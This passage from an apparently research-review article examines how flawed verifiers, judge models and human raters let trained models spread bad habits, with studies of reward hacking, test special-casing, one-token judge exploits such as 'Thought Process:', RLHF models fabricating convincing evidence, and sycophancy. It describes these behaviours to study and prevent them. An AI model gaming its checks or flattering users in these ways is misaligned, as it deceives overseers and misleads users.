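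Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with the original checker and one with a checker that renames the trains. With the original checker, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250 and then diverged. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one training run per checker, but the runs differed only in the checker, and the gap is large.

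### Varied bugs that did not spread

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines what happens when weak tests let ordinary bugs through. The study was preregistered, meaning it fixed its main predictions and analyses before the data existed. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Five runs used those tests as the reward, and five used about 105 generated tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps.

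The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward, but this hardly affected what the models learned. On 292 other problems, models trained with the strong tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the results rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although a slow rise could have gone undetected for one of the models.

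An audit that took little compute predicted, before training, which problems would produce the most false positives. For each problem, it sampled 16 solutions from the untrained model and measured the share of solutions passing the weak tests that failed the strong ones. This share had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded attempts on the problem that were false positives during training. (Spearman correlation compares rankings, and 1 means the two rankings are identical.) On the problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

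In about 12% of the groups where at least one attempt passed the weak tests, every passing attempt was a false positive, so all of the positive weight went to programs that failed the strong tests.

The bugs probably stayed at the same level because they had too little in common. The problem with the most genuinely wrong programs had 55, all different. A bug that passes on one problem doesn't help on others. Even on its own problem, it earns the same reward as a correct program, so training doesn't favor it over correct code. The closest thing to a shared habit would be carelessness, but the tests for most other problems reject careless code. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, which suggests that the tests were only accepting existing mistakes.

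This explanation fits the earlier multiplication experiment, in which a wrong answer shared by all questions survived training much better than wrong answers that differed between questions. But the MBPP models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. A larger model might find a flaw shared by the weak tests of many problems, such as a failure to check unusual inputs, and learn not to handle them.

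### Judge models that accept empty answers

Judge models have false positives that are very easy to repeat. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this when a training run collapsed. Given a question and a reference answer, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had to decide whether the model's response matched the reference. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were only generic openings. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

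Zhao and colleagues then gave several judges ten replies that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". These are the shares that the judges accepted on a mixed set of factual and commonsense questions:

| Judge | Average over the ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
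| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

All of these judges are now old, and their acceptance rates depended on the questions. o1 accepted an average of 6.0% of the empty replies across the study's five question sets.

An empty reply such as "Thought process:" is a very repeatable hack because the same few characters work on many questions. Models already begin many answers with such phrases, so they only have to learn to stop early. Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge, accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time on the mixed set. At that rate, the empty reply has an acceptance ratio above 1 as long as fewer than 67% of real attempts pass.

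Chance still affects whether a model finds the hack. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs and within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning the judge to reject the known hacks prevented these collapses, but a new search found other replies that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues tried a more general repair. They added 20,000 opening sentences from model answers, all labeled as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The resulting judges rejected almost all of the ten test replies, none of which had appeared in that training data. But the researchers never trained a model against the repaired judges, so it is unclear how long the protection would last.

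### Why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, fine-tuned a small judge model to recognize correct math answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed set of such cases, the share of correct answers that it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%.

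They then used the original and the fine-tuned judge in separate GRPO runs, with GPT-4o as an independent check. With the original judge, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps without a matching rise in GPT-4o's verdicts. The model had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, and its accuracy collapsed. Training had gone well until then, and the best version of this model reached 59.9% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the best one from the other run.

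A fixed test set can miss such a weakness because its answers come from models that haven't yet been trained against the judge. Suppose judges X and Y both accept 90% of right answers. X accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 80% of blank ones, while Y accepts 20% of ordinary wrong answers and no blank ones. If one in 1,000 wrong answers in the test set is blank, the false positive rate is about 10% for X and 20% for Y, so X looks clearly better.

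If X and Y are both used to train a model that gets 40% of questions right when it tries, X accepts 42% of the model's real attempts and 80% of its blanks. Blanks therefore have an acceptance ratio of 1.9 and become more common with training. Y accepts 48% of real attempts and no blanks. As blanks become more common, X's false positive rate climbs toward 80%, although the judge hasn't changed.

Huang and colleagues also tested both judges on 471 problems with several kinds of fake answer. The table gives the share accepted:

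| Kind of fake answer | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Opens by asserting that the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Claims to have verified the answer | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Web formatting code | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Instructions aimed at the judge | 5.3% | 16.1% |

Fine-tuning made the judge more vulnerable to most of these, but less vulnerable to gibberish, which was one of the two hacks the model learned. The averages therefore don't fully explain which hacks it learned. Each row covers several strings, and a model in training needs only one that nearly always works. An audit of a judge should report the result for the string that fools it most often, as well as the average.

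Judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning did much better. Two of them accepted at most 1.1% of any kind of fake answer in the table. They may have done better because several of the fake answers work by disrupting the judge's reasoning.

### Strict and weak filters on the same model

Most of the experiments so far used reinforcement learning, but Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (*The Verifier is the Curriculum*, 2026) compared strict and weak verifiers in ordinary trace filtering. They had Qwen3-14B write complete video games from short descriptions. They avoided the benchmark's own judge, a model that looks at the running game, because it was easy to fool. Replacing plain rectangles with artwork, even randomly chosen artwork, multiplied the judge's art score by 1.8 with the game's code unchanged.

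The strict filter kept a project only if it started without errors. The weak filter only opened and closed the project, which most errors didn't prevent. It accepted all 73 projects that started without errors and 814 of the 815 that didn't, giving it a Youden's index of about 0.001.

A filter like that should change almost nothing. Before filtering, 8.8% of the model's projects for new kinds of game started cleanly. After one round, 13.6% did with the strict filter and 8.6% with the weak one. Each training set contained 67 filtered projects, but 54 of those from the weak filter were broken.

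In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 1,300 programs for APPS problems and varied how many were correct. The model's success rate on other problems rose by 7.4 points when all the programs were correct, 3.6 when half were, and 1.9 when a quarter were, so the gain was nearly proportional to the share of correct programs. The wrong programs failed in many ways on many problems, so they mostly seem to have taken the place of useful examples without teaching the model a new habit.

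False negatives do almost no harm under a hard filter. When Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct programs for each problem but kept the training set the same size, the success rate fell by 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58 points. False negatives do more harm under GRPO, because it makes the attempts that a verifier rejects less likely. When the verifier wrongly rejected a quarter of correct attempts, the model's true score on its training problems was 0.608, compared with 0.696 with clean rewards.

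Even when every program in the training set was correct, the model's success rate rose only from 20.4% to about 28%. Each new problem needs a different program, so a model can't learn to be correct by copying. But it can copy a habit, such as listing labels or stopping after an opening phrase, without solving the problem, so the same number of false positives could do much more harm if they all showed that habit. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which hacks in 1.2% of the training traces were enough to prime some models to hack later.

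### Hacking without false positives

Correct labels do not always prevent hacking. In an experiment described earlier, GPT-4o-mini special-cased more often after the experimenters removed the instruction to pass the tests from the prompts and trained it on traces in which it never special-cased. Many problems where special-casing was tempting stayed in the training set, because the experimenters had sampled ten attempts at each problem and could often find an honest one even where special-casing was common. This weakens one possible explanation, that the filter had mainly left problems where special-casing made little sense, along with traces that discussed it anyway.

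The Qwen3-4B test bed produced a milder version of this result with the same prompts throughout. The researchers used a perfect monitor to remove every successful hack from the GRPO updates, but hacking still rose to 0.9%. Other attempts to replace the testing function, including ones in which the model also solved the problem, remained in the data and became more common. When the researchers penalized the hacks instead of removing them, hacking stayed at about 0%.

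False positives are therefore enough to spread a hack, but a hack can also spread without them. Counting false positives means classifying each trace by its outcome, which overlooks suspicious reasoning in traces that end in honest code. A developer could catch some of this by calculating a separate acceptance ratio for such reasoning. Even that ratio would not have revealed the problem with GPT-4o-mini, which came from the change in the prompts rather than the filter's choice of traces.

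## Raters who favor confident or flattering answers

Raters often lack the time to check an answer's substance, so its tone influences their verdict. If a confident tone makes wrong answers look right, the false positive rate is higher for confident answers than for hesitant ones. Raters who share a user's mistaken belief also tend to accept answers that repeat it and reject good answers that correct it, so false positives and false negatives both favor agreement with the user.

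### Confident wrong answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone by telling five language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The models produced news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the task:

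| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Even if every mark was right, crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the assertive answers that contained errors, so their false positive rate was at least 91%. For cautious answers, it was at least 43%. The size of the gap is uncertain because both figures are lower limits and the researchers checked about 60 answers per tone. Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up online, but many apparently did not.

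A more direct test keeps the mistakes the same and changes only the tone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong turns, but only 34% when the same turns included a hedge. Hedging therefore cut the false positive rate by 25 points, although the test covered only 36 wrong turns. When hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, they also appeared on 13 correct turns, and none of the changes in acceptance were statistically significant.

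Confidence is some evidence that an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models' answers were wrong 64.0% of the time when hedged and 40.2% of the time when unhedged. Even a perfect filter would therefore make unhedged answers more common, with an acceptance ratio of about 1.7 relative to hedged ones. But a rater who accepted only unhedged answers, and accepted all of them, would do badly, letting through 88.9% of the right answers and 75.3% of the wrong ones, for a Youden's index of only 0.14.

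### Training on what convinces raters

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer sounded and its overall quality score. Training on such scores could make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on human preferences with reinforcement learning, did sound more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. This is only weak evidence, because the models also differed in many other ways.

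*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually takes its rewards from a reward model trained on raters' choices. In one task, the models answered questions about a long story and argued for their answers. In the other, they wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program.

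Training made people approve the models' work more often but barely changed how often it was correct. The table shows the raters' false positive rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from general user votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
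| Programs, two easy tests per problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models fabricated more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that raters wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training setup. The reward models for the story task weren't given the story. The model in training was given such a short excerpt that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three setups with the full story, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little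 and its accuracy didn't fall.

They did not repeat the human study, but the flaw doesn't undo its result, because the raters had the story and the trained models' wrong answers still fooled them more often. The flaw does change the likely explanation. A reward model without the story can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its Youden's index is near zero and the style of the argument largely determines the score. The experiment is good evidence of what can happen when a filter can't check the substance of an answer, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

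### Votes for agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model that correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

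Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the mistake. The reward model for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

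Best-of-n selection with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured, while two forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so human votes can't be the only cause.

Agreement is often the right response, and counting it all as sycophancy exaggerates the raters' errors. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a judge model to grade both the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied it to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and to Community Alignment, a set of choices by annotators in five countries. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer won minus the share in which it lost, for invalid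 claims about moral or personal matters:

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap on invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was deserved, since the gap on valid factual claims was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement even more strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

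Correct votes can also teach a model a harmful habit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may rightly favor answers that agree with them, yet the model may learn that agreement itself is rewarded. Similarly, in the earlier arithmetic experiment, models trained on mostly correct hints went on to follow wrong ones.

### From votes to reward scores

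Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically how raters' choices affect a model's sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, so every answer that agrees is bad, and ask when a reward model will score answers that agree with the user above answers that correct the user.

Reward models commonly learn from choices through the Bradley-Terry model. If an agreeing answer has score r1 and a correcting answer has score r0, the model assumes that raters prefer the agreeing one with probability

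P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r0))

Solving for the difference in scores gives

r1 − r0 = ln[P / (1 − P)]

The right-hand side is the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction. If they choose it 60% of the time, its score is 0.41 higher than the correction's. If they choose it half the time, the scores are equal.

A prompt has many possible agreeing answers and many possible correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over all pairs with one answer of each kind. Pairs of two answers of the same kind don't affect this gap.

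The average log-odds can have a different sign from the raters' overall preference. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters prefer agreement in 54% of the pairs, yet the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections higher scores on average. This happens because the log-odds of a near-certain loss is large enough in magnitude to outweigh many narrow wins.

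Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Let ε be the average error in the predicted probabilities for the mixed pairs, and suppose both the real and the predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then the gap in average scores is at least the average log-odds minus ε / [δ(1 − δ)]. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the subtracted term is 0.22. The log-odds of a steady 56% preference for agreement just exceed this, so the gap would be positive, while with a 54% preference it might not be.

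This theory assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any scores. An actual reward model can add biases that its raters don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features such as flattery, wordiness and vagueness in pairs of answers. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models, but at −0.12 with people's choices. So collecting better votes may not be enough to remove the bias.

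### From reward scores to behavior

Shapira and colleagues then treat the scores as fixed and calculate how selection changes a model. They start from the same KL-penalized baseline as in the multiplication experiment. With this baseline, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(kr), where r is the answer's score and k = 1/β is the strength of selection.

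Let h be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the share of agreeing answers is then

Cov(h, e^(kr)) / (average of e^(kr))

where both quantities come from the starting model's answers. This is the Price equation with the weight e^(kr) in place of a verdict of accept or reject. The odds of agreement grow by a factor of M1/M0, where M1 is the average weight of agreeing answers and M0 that of correcting answers. This ratio does the same job as the acceptance ratio of a hard filter.

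When k is small, the weight e^(kr) is close to 1 + kr, so agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average score than other answers. The raters' log-odds determine this difference in averages. When k is large, the weight grows so steeply with the score r that a few very high scores can matter more than the average.

Best-of-n has a similar formula. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Ignoring ties, the answer wins if the other n − 1 attempts all score lower, which has probability U^(n−1). The change in the share of agreeing answers is

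n × Cov(h, U^(n−1))

With n = 8, an answer at the 90th percentile is 3.8 times as common among the winners as among all attempts, and a median answer is one sixteenth as common.

Stronger selection can reverse the direction. Suppose a model agrees with the user's false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1. Of the corrections, 95% score 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, score 4, so corrections average 0.2.

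| Selection | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| KL-penalized training, k = 0.5 | 35% |
| KL-penalized training, k = 1 | 24% |
| KL-penalized training, k = 2 | 2% |
| Best of 2 | 49% |
| Best of 8 | 71% |
| Best of 32 | 32% |
| Best of 128 | 1% |

Only a quarter of sets of eight attempts include an excellent correction. In the rest, an answer that agrees with the user usually scores highest. A set of 128 attempts almost certainly includes an excellent correction.

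Strong selection can also increase flattery even when weak selection reduces it. This happens if a reward model gives most flattering answers low scores but gives a few very flattering ones exceptionally high scores. Comparing average scores would miss this, so a developer should also compare the highest-scoring flattering and non-flattering answers.

### Testing the predictions

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by giving a language model opposite instructions. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

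The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger model within this size range did not help. But the instructions may also have changed the tone or length of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for either, so some of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for an encouraging style.

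They then divided the prompts by whether agreeing or corrective answers scored higher, and applied best-of-n to answers from a different model that had not been instructed to agree or to correct. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. Some agreement with the theory was likely because the same reward model divided the prompts and selected the answers. But the result shows that scores for artificial answers can predict the effect of selection on ordinary ones.

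A version of this model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so the count of prompts alone doesn't explain this result. Large score gaps favoring sycophantic answers on a minority of prompts could have outweighed small gaps favoring corrections on the rest, but the comparison does not establish that this happened.

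### A minimal penalty for agreement

If a reward favors agreement with false beliefs, a developer can subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with one. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making such agreement more common:

λ = ln(M1/M0) / k, or zero if M1 is less than M0

In the example with k = 0.5, M1 is 1.65 and M0 is 1.32, so the penalty is 0.45. Subtracting it from each agreeing answer's score makes the two average weights equal, and agreement stays at 30%. At k = 1 no penalty is needed, because training already makes agreement rarer. Of all the models that keep agreement from rising above 30%, the penalized one is closest, in KL divergence, to the model that the original reward would have produced.

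The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that starts out sycophantic stays that way. Calculating the penalty separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation. A single average penalty is more practical, but it allows sycophancy to increase on some prompts. Both versions need a detector for answers that endorse a false belief. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer relies on a false premise without stating it, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

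Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tests a similar one. A judge model compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The reward fitted to the judge's choices still favored sycophantic answers, so the bias can appear even when an AI judge with explicit rules replaces human raters. A penalty on sycophancy made three models' comments on a text depend less on whether the user had said they liked the text, even for kinds of text absent from the training data. Some dependence remained, partly because sycophancy was graded imprecisely.

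Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much a judge's instructions affect sycophancy. They searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's rubric emphasized one of these values than when the rubric suppressed that value. Well-meant instructions can therefore increase sycophancy, but the result doesn't show that they usually do, because values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

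*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists evidence that reward models favor overconfidence, agreement and length, and argues that correcting only one of these biases can push training toward the others. A developer who penalizes agreement should therefore check whether answers become longer or more confident.

### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Raters may favor agreement because it seems kind, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, since someone who writes a misconception into a prompt probably believes it. The large gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions,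 so comparing them can't isolate the effect.

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings of this kind. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

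OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the account gives no results from training without the new reward, so the size of that reward's contribution is unknown.

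The checks before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI relied partly on A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they could easily share the new reward's bias, and a check that shares a filter's bias is much less useful for catching the filter's errors.

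*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts "Love" reactions from users. Over ten updates to a chatbot, the predicted and actual rates of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95. That is strong evidence that the reward model predicted the reaction, but it doesn't show that the answers were good. The paper cautions that this reward, used alone, would mainly capture positive tone, and recommends combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

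### When a preference is an error

Users may have good reasons to want warmth or confidence. Someone who asks for encouragement before an exam may be best served by a warm answer, and someone following a recipe may not want a caveat at every step. A vote for such an answer is an error only relative to a stated aim. It may be a false positive if the aim is accurate advice, but it can't be wrong if the aim is to please the user at the moment of voting, because the vote then defines true quality.

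If the filter accepts flattering answers more often than others, flattery becomes more common in the trained model, whatever the developer's aim. The aim determines only whether the increase is an improvement or an error to correct.

Votes alone can't show whether style is a bias or a real sign of quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that an earlier adjustment of Chatbot Arena's rankings for length and formatting changed the order of the models but could not answer this question. Asking people what they value doesn't answer it either. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), response length had the strongest association with ratings, but the survey of people's priorities had left it out.

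People's tastes are also less uniform than the objection implies. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that arena votes, unlike other preference data, did not appear to favor politeness. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that preferred answers sounded slightly less human-like than rejected ones, although the reverse was true for greetings. A developer who assumes everyone wants warmth may therefore misread the votes.

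The objection is weakest when a user holds a false belief that matters to a decision, since the user may be satisfied because they don't know the answer is wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, so asking users whether a model flatters them is a poor way to check.

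Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a workable standard. Their grader counts agreement as an error only when a claim calls for correction, and it has separate categories for matters of faith or values and for personal experiences that others can't verify. Even with detailed definitions, the grader differed from the majority verdict of three researchers on about 8% of 299 examples.

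## What happens over repeated rounds of filtering

Many developers use each new model to produce the traces that train the next one. If the acceptance ratio R stays the same, every round multiplies the habit's odds by R:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × R^n

The table applies this rule to filters A and B from the earlier example. They have the same overall error rates, but B is more likely to wrongly accept a trace if it shows a test-gaming habit, which initially appears in 5% of traces.

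| Rounds of filtering | Habit with filter A (R = 0.418) | Habit with filter B (R = 1.76) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 47% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 94% |

With B, the habit gains only 3.5 percentage points in the first round but about 14 in the sixth. Starting each round's fine-tuning from the original weights would not prevent this if the model copies its data, because the traces pass the habit from one round to the next.

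A rare habit takes longer to spread. If it starts in one trace in 10,000 and doesn't disappear by chance, filter B needs about 16 rounds to bring it to half of all traces, compared with about five rounds from a start of 5%. Small biases compound too. At an R of 1.1, a habit takes 31 rounds to grow from 5% to half. That would be a long time for a developer who trains a few models a year, but a loop that retrains every five hours, as Cursor's can, gets through 31 rounds in a week. (Each of Cursor's updates probably changes the model much less than a full round of filtering and copying would.)

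Filter B accepts 53% of traces at the start and 88% after ten rounds, while the share of good traces falls from 48% to 13%. Someone tracking only the pass rate would think the model was steadily improving.

### When the acceptance ratio changes

These figures assume that honest attempts (traces without the habit) never improve, but filtering also selects for correct work. Half of the honest attempts are good at the start, and 92% of those that filter B accepts in the first round are good. If the next model matched that figure, B would accept 88% of its honest attempts and 91% of its traces with the habit, so R would be barely above 1. The habit would peak at 8.7% after two rounds, then slowly decline, because B accepts good traces slightly more often than bad traces with the habit (95% against 90%).

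Suppose the share of honest attempts that are good rises by five points per round, from 50% in the first to 95% in the tenth. The habit then reaches 41% after ten rounds instead of 94%. Filter B stops favoring the habit only when about 95% of honest attempts are good. Models rarely improve by five points per round. Zhou and colleagues' model improved modestly on other problems even when it was trained only on correct programs.

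The model may also get better at gaming the tests. Filter B rejects a tenth of the bad traces with the habit, perhaps because the special-casing code has bugs. If later models avoid such bugs, F1 rises from 0.9 to 1 and B accepts 99.5% of traces with the habit. Honest attempts could then never match that acceptance rate, because B accepts only 95% of them even when they are all good.

Selection weakens when a filter accepts almost everything. If a filter accepts 90% of honest attempts, R is at most 1.11, because no acceptance rate can exceed 100%. Reinforcement learning can stop altogether. When Arunkumar and colleagues used a verifier that checked only outcomes, the reward stayed at its maximum and training skipped almost every step. At that point a habit stops spreading, but the reward does not make it rarer.

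Repairing a filter doesn't undo what earlier rounds have done. If a developer replaces B with A after five rounds, the habit falls from 47% to 27%, 13% and 6% over the next three rounds, and drops below its original 5% only in the fourth. If the model has stopped making honest attempts by the time of the replacement, even a perfect filter will have no such attempts to keep.

Some developers regularly retrain a reward model on the current model's outputs so it learns to recognize new exploits. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show how this retraining can instead reinforce the reward model's errors. The model in training concentrates on outputs that the reward model overrates, and those outputs then make up much of the reward model's new training data. In small-scale experiments, this was especially likely to reinforce errors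 when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. They propose a penalty based on how the model's outputs would shift the next reward model, which prevented the problem in their tests, including one with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

### What repeated selection converges to

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a loop modeled on image generators such as Midjourney, which show a user several versions of a picture and let them choose one. In each round, the model produces K candidates, and a user picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. The next model copies the distribution of the picks.

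Each round multiplies an output's frequency by a factor that depends on its reward, r, and on the rewards of the outputs it competes with. This factor is always less than K. When K is very large, the factor is proportional to e^r, so t rounds multiply the original frequency by a factor proportional to e^(tr). A single run of KL-penalized training with a penalty strength of 1/t has the same effect, so adding rounds is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty.

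Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

[(K − 1)/K] × Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can reach. The more the outputs differ in reward, the faster the average rises. As the outputs become more alike, progress slows, and in the end only those with the highest reward remain.

The same reasoning applies to a filter that accepts or rejects traces. If the model copies every feature of the kept traces, including their quality, the kind of trace that the filter accepts most often eventually becomes the most common. Filter B accepts good work most often, but only by a small margin. If the model learns to game the tests without bugs, filter B accepts those traces more often than good work.

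Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the model produced 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward was not tied to any particular class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of images became increasingly uneven.

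*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier with biased knowledge in linear regression, which estimates the coefficients of an equation from noisy data. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a data point only if it is close enough to the value that estimate predicts. In every round, the current model generates data, the verifier filters it, and a new model is fitted to the accepted data.

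The models converge to the verifier's estimate, provided the number of accepted points keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change what the models converge to. If the verifier is slightly biased, the models can improve at first, because filtering removes random errors, and then level off or get worse as the bias begins to dominate. A developer therefore can't infer from two or three good rounds that the next ones will be safe.

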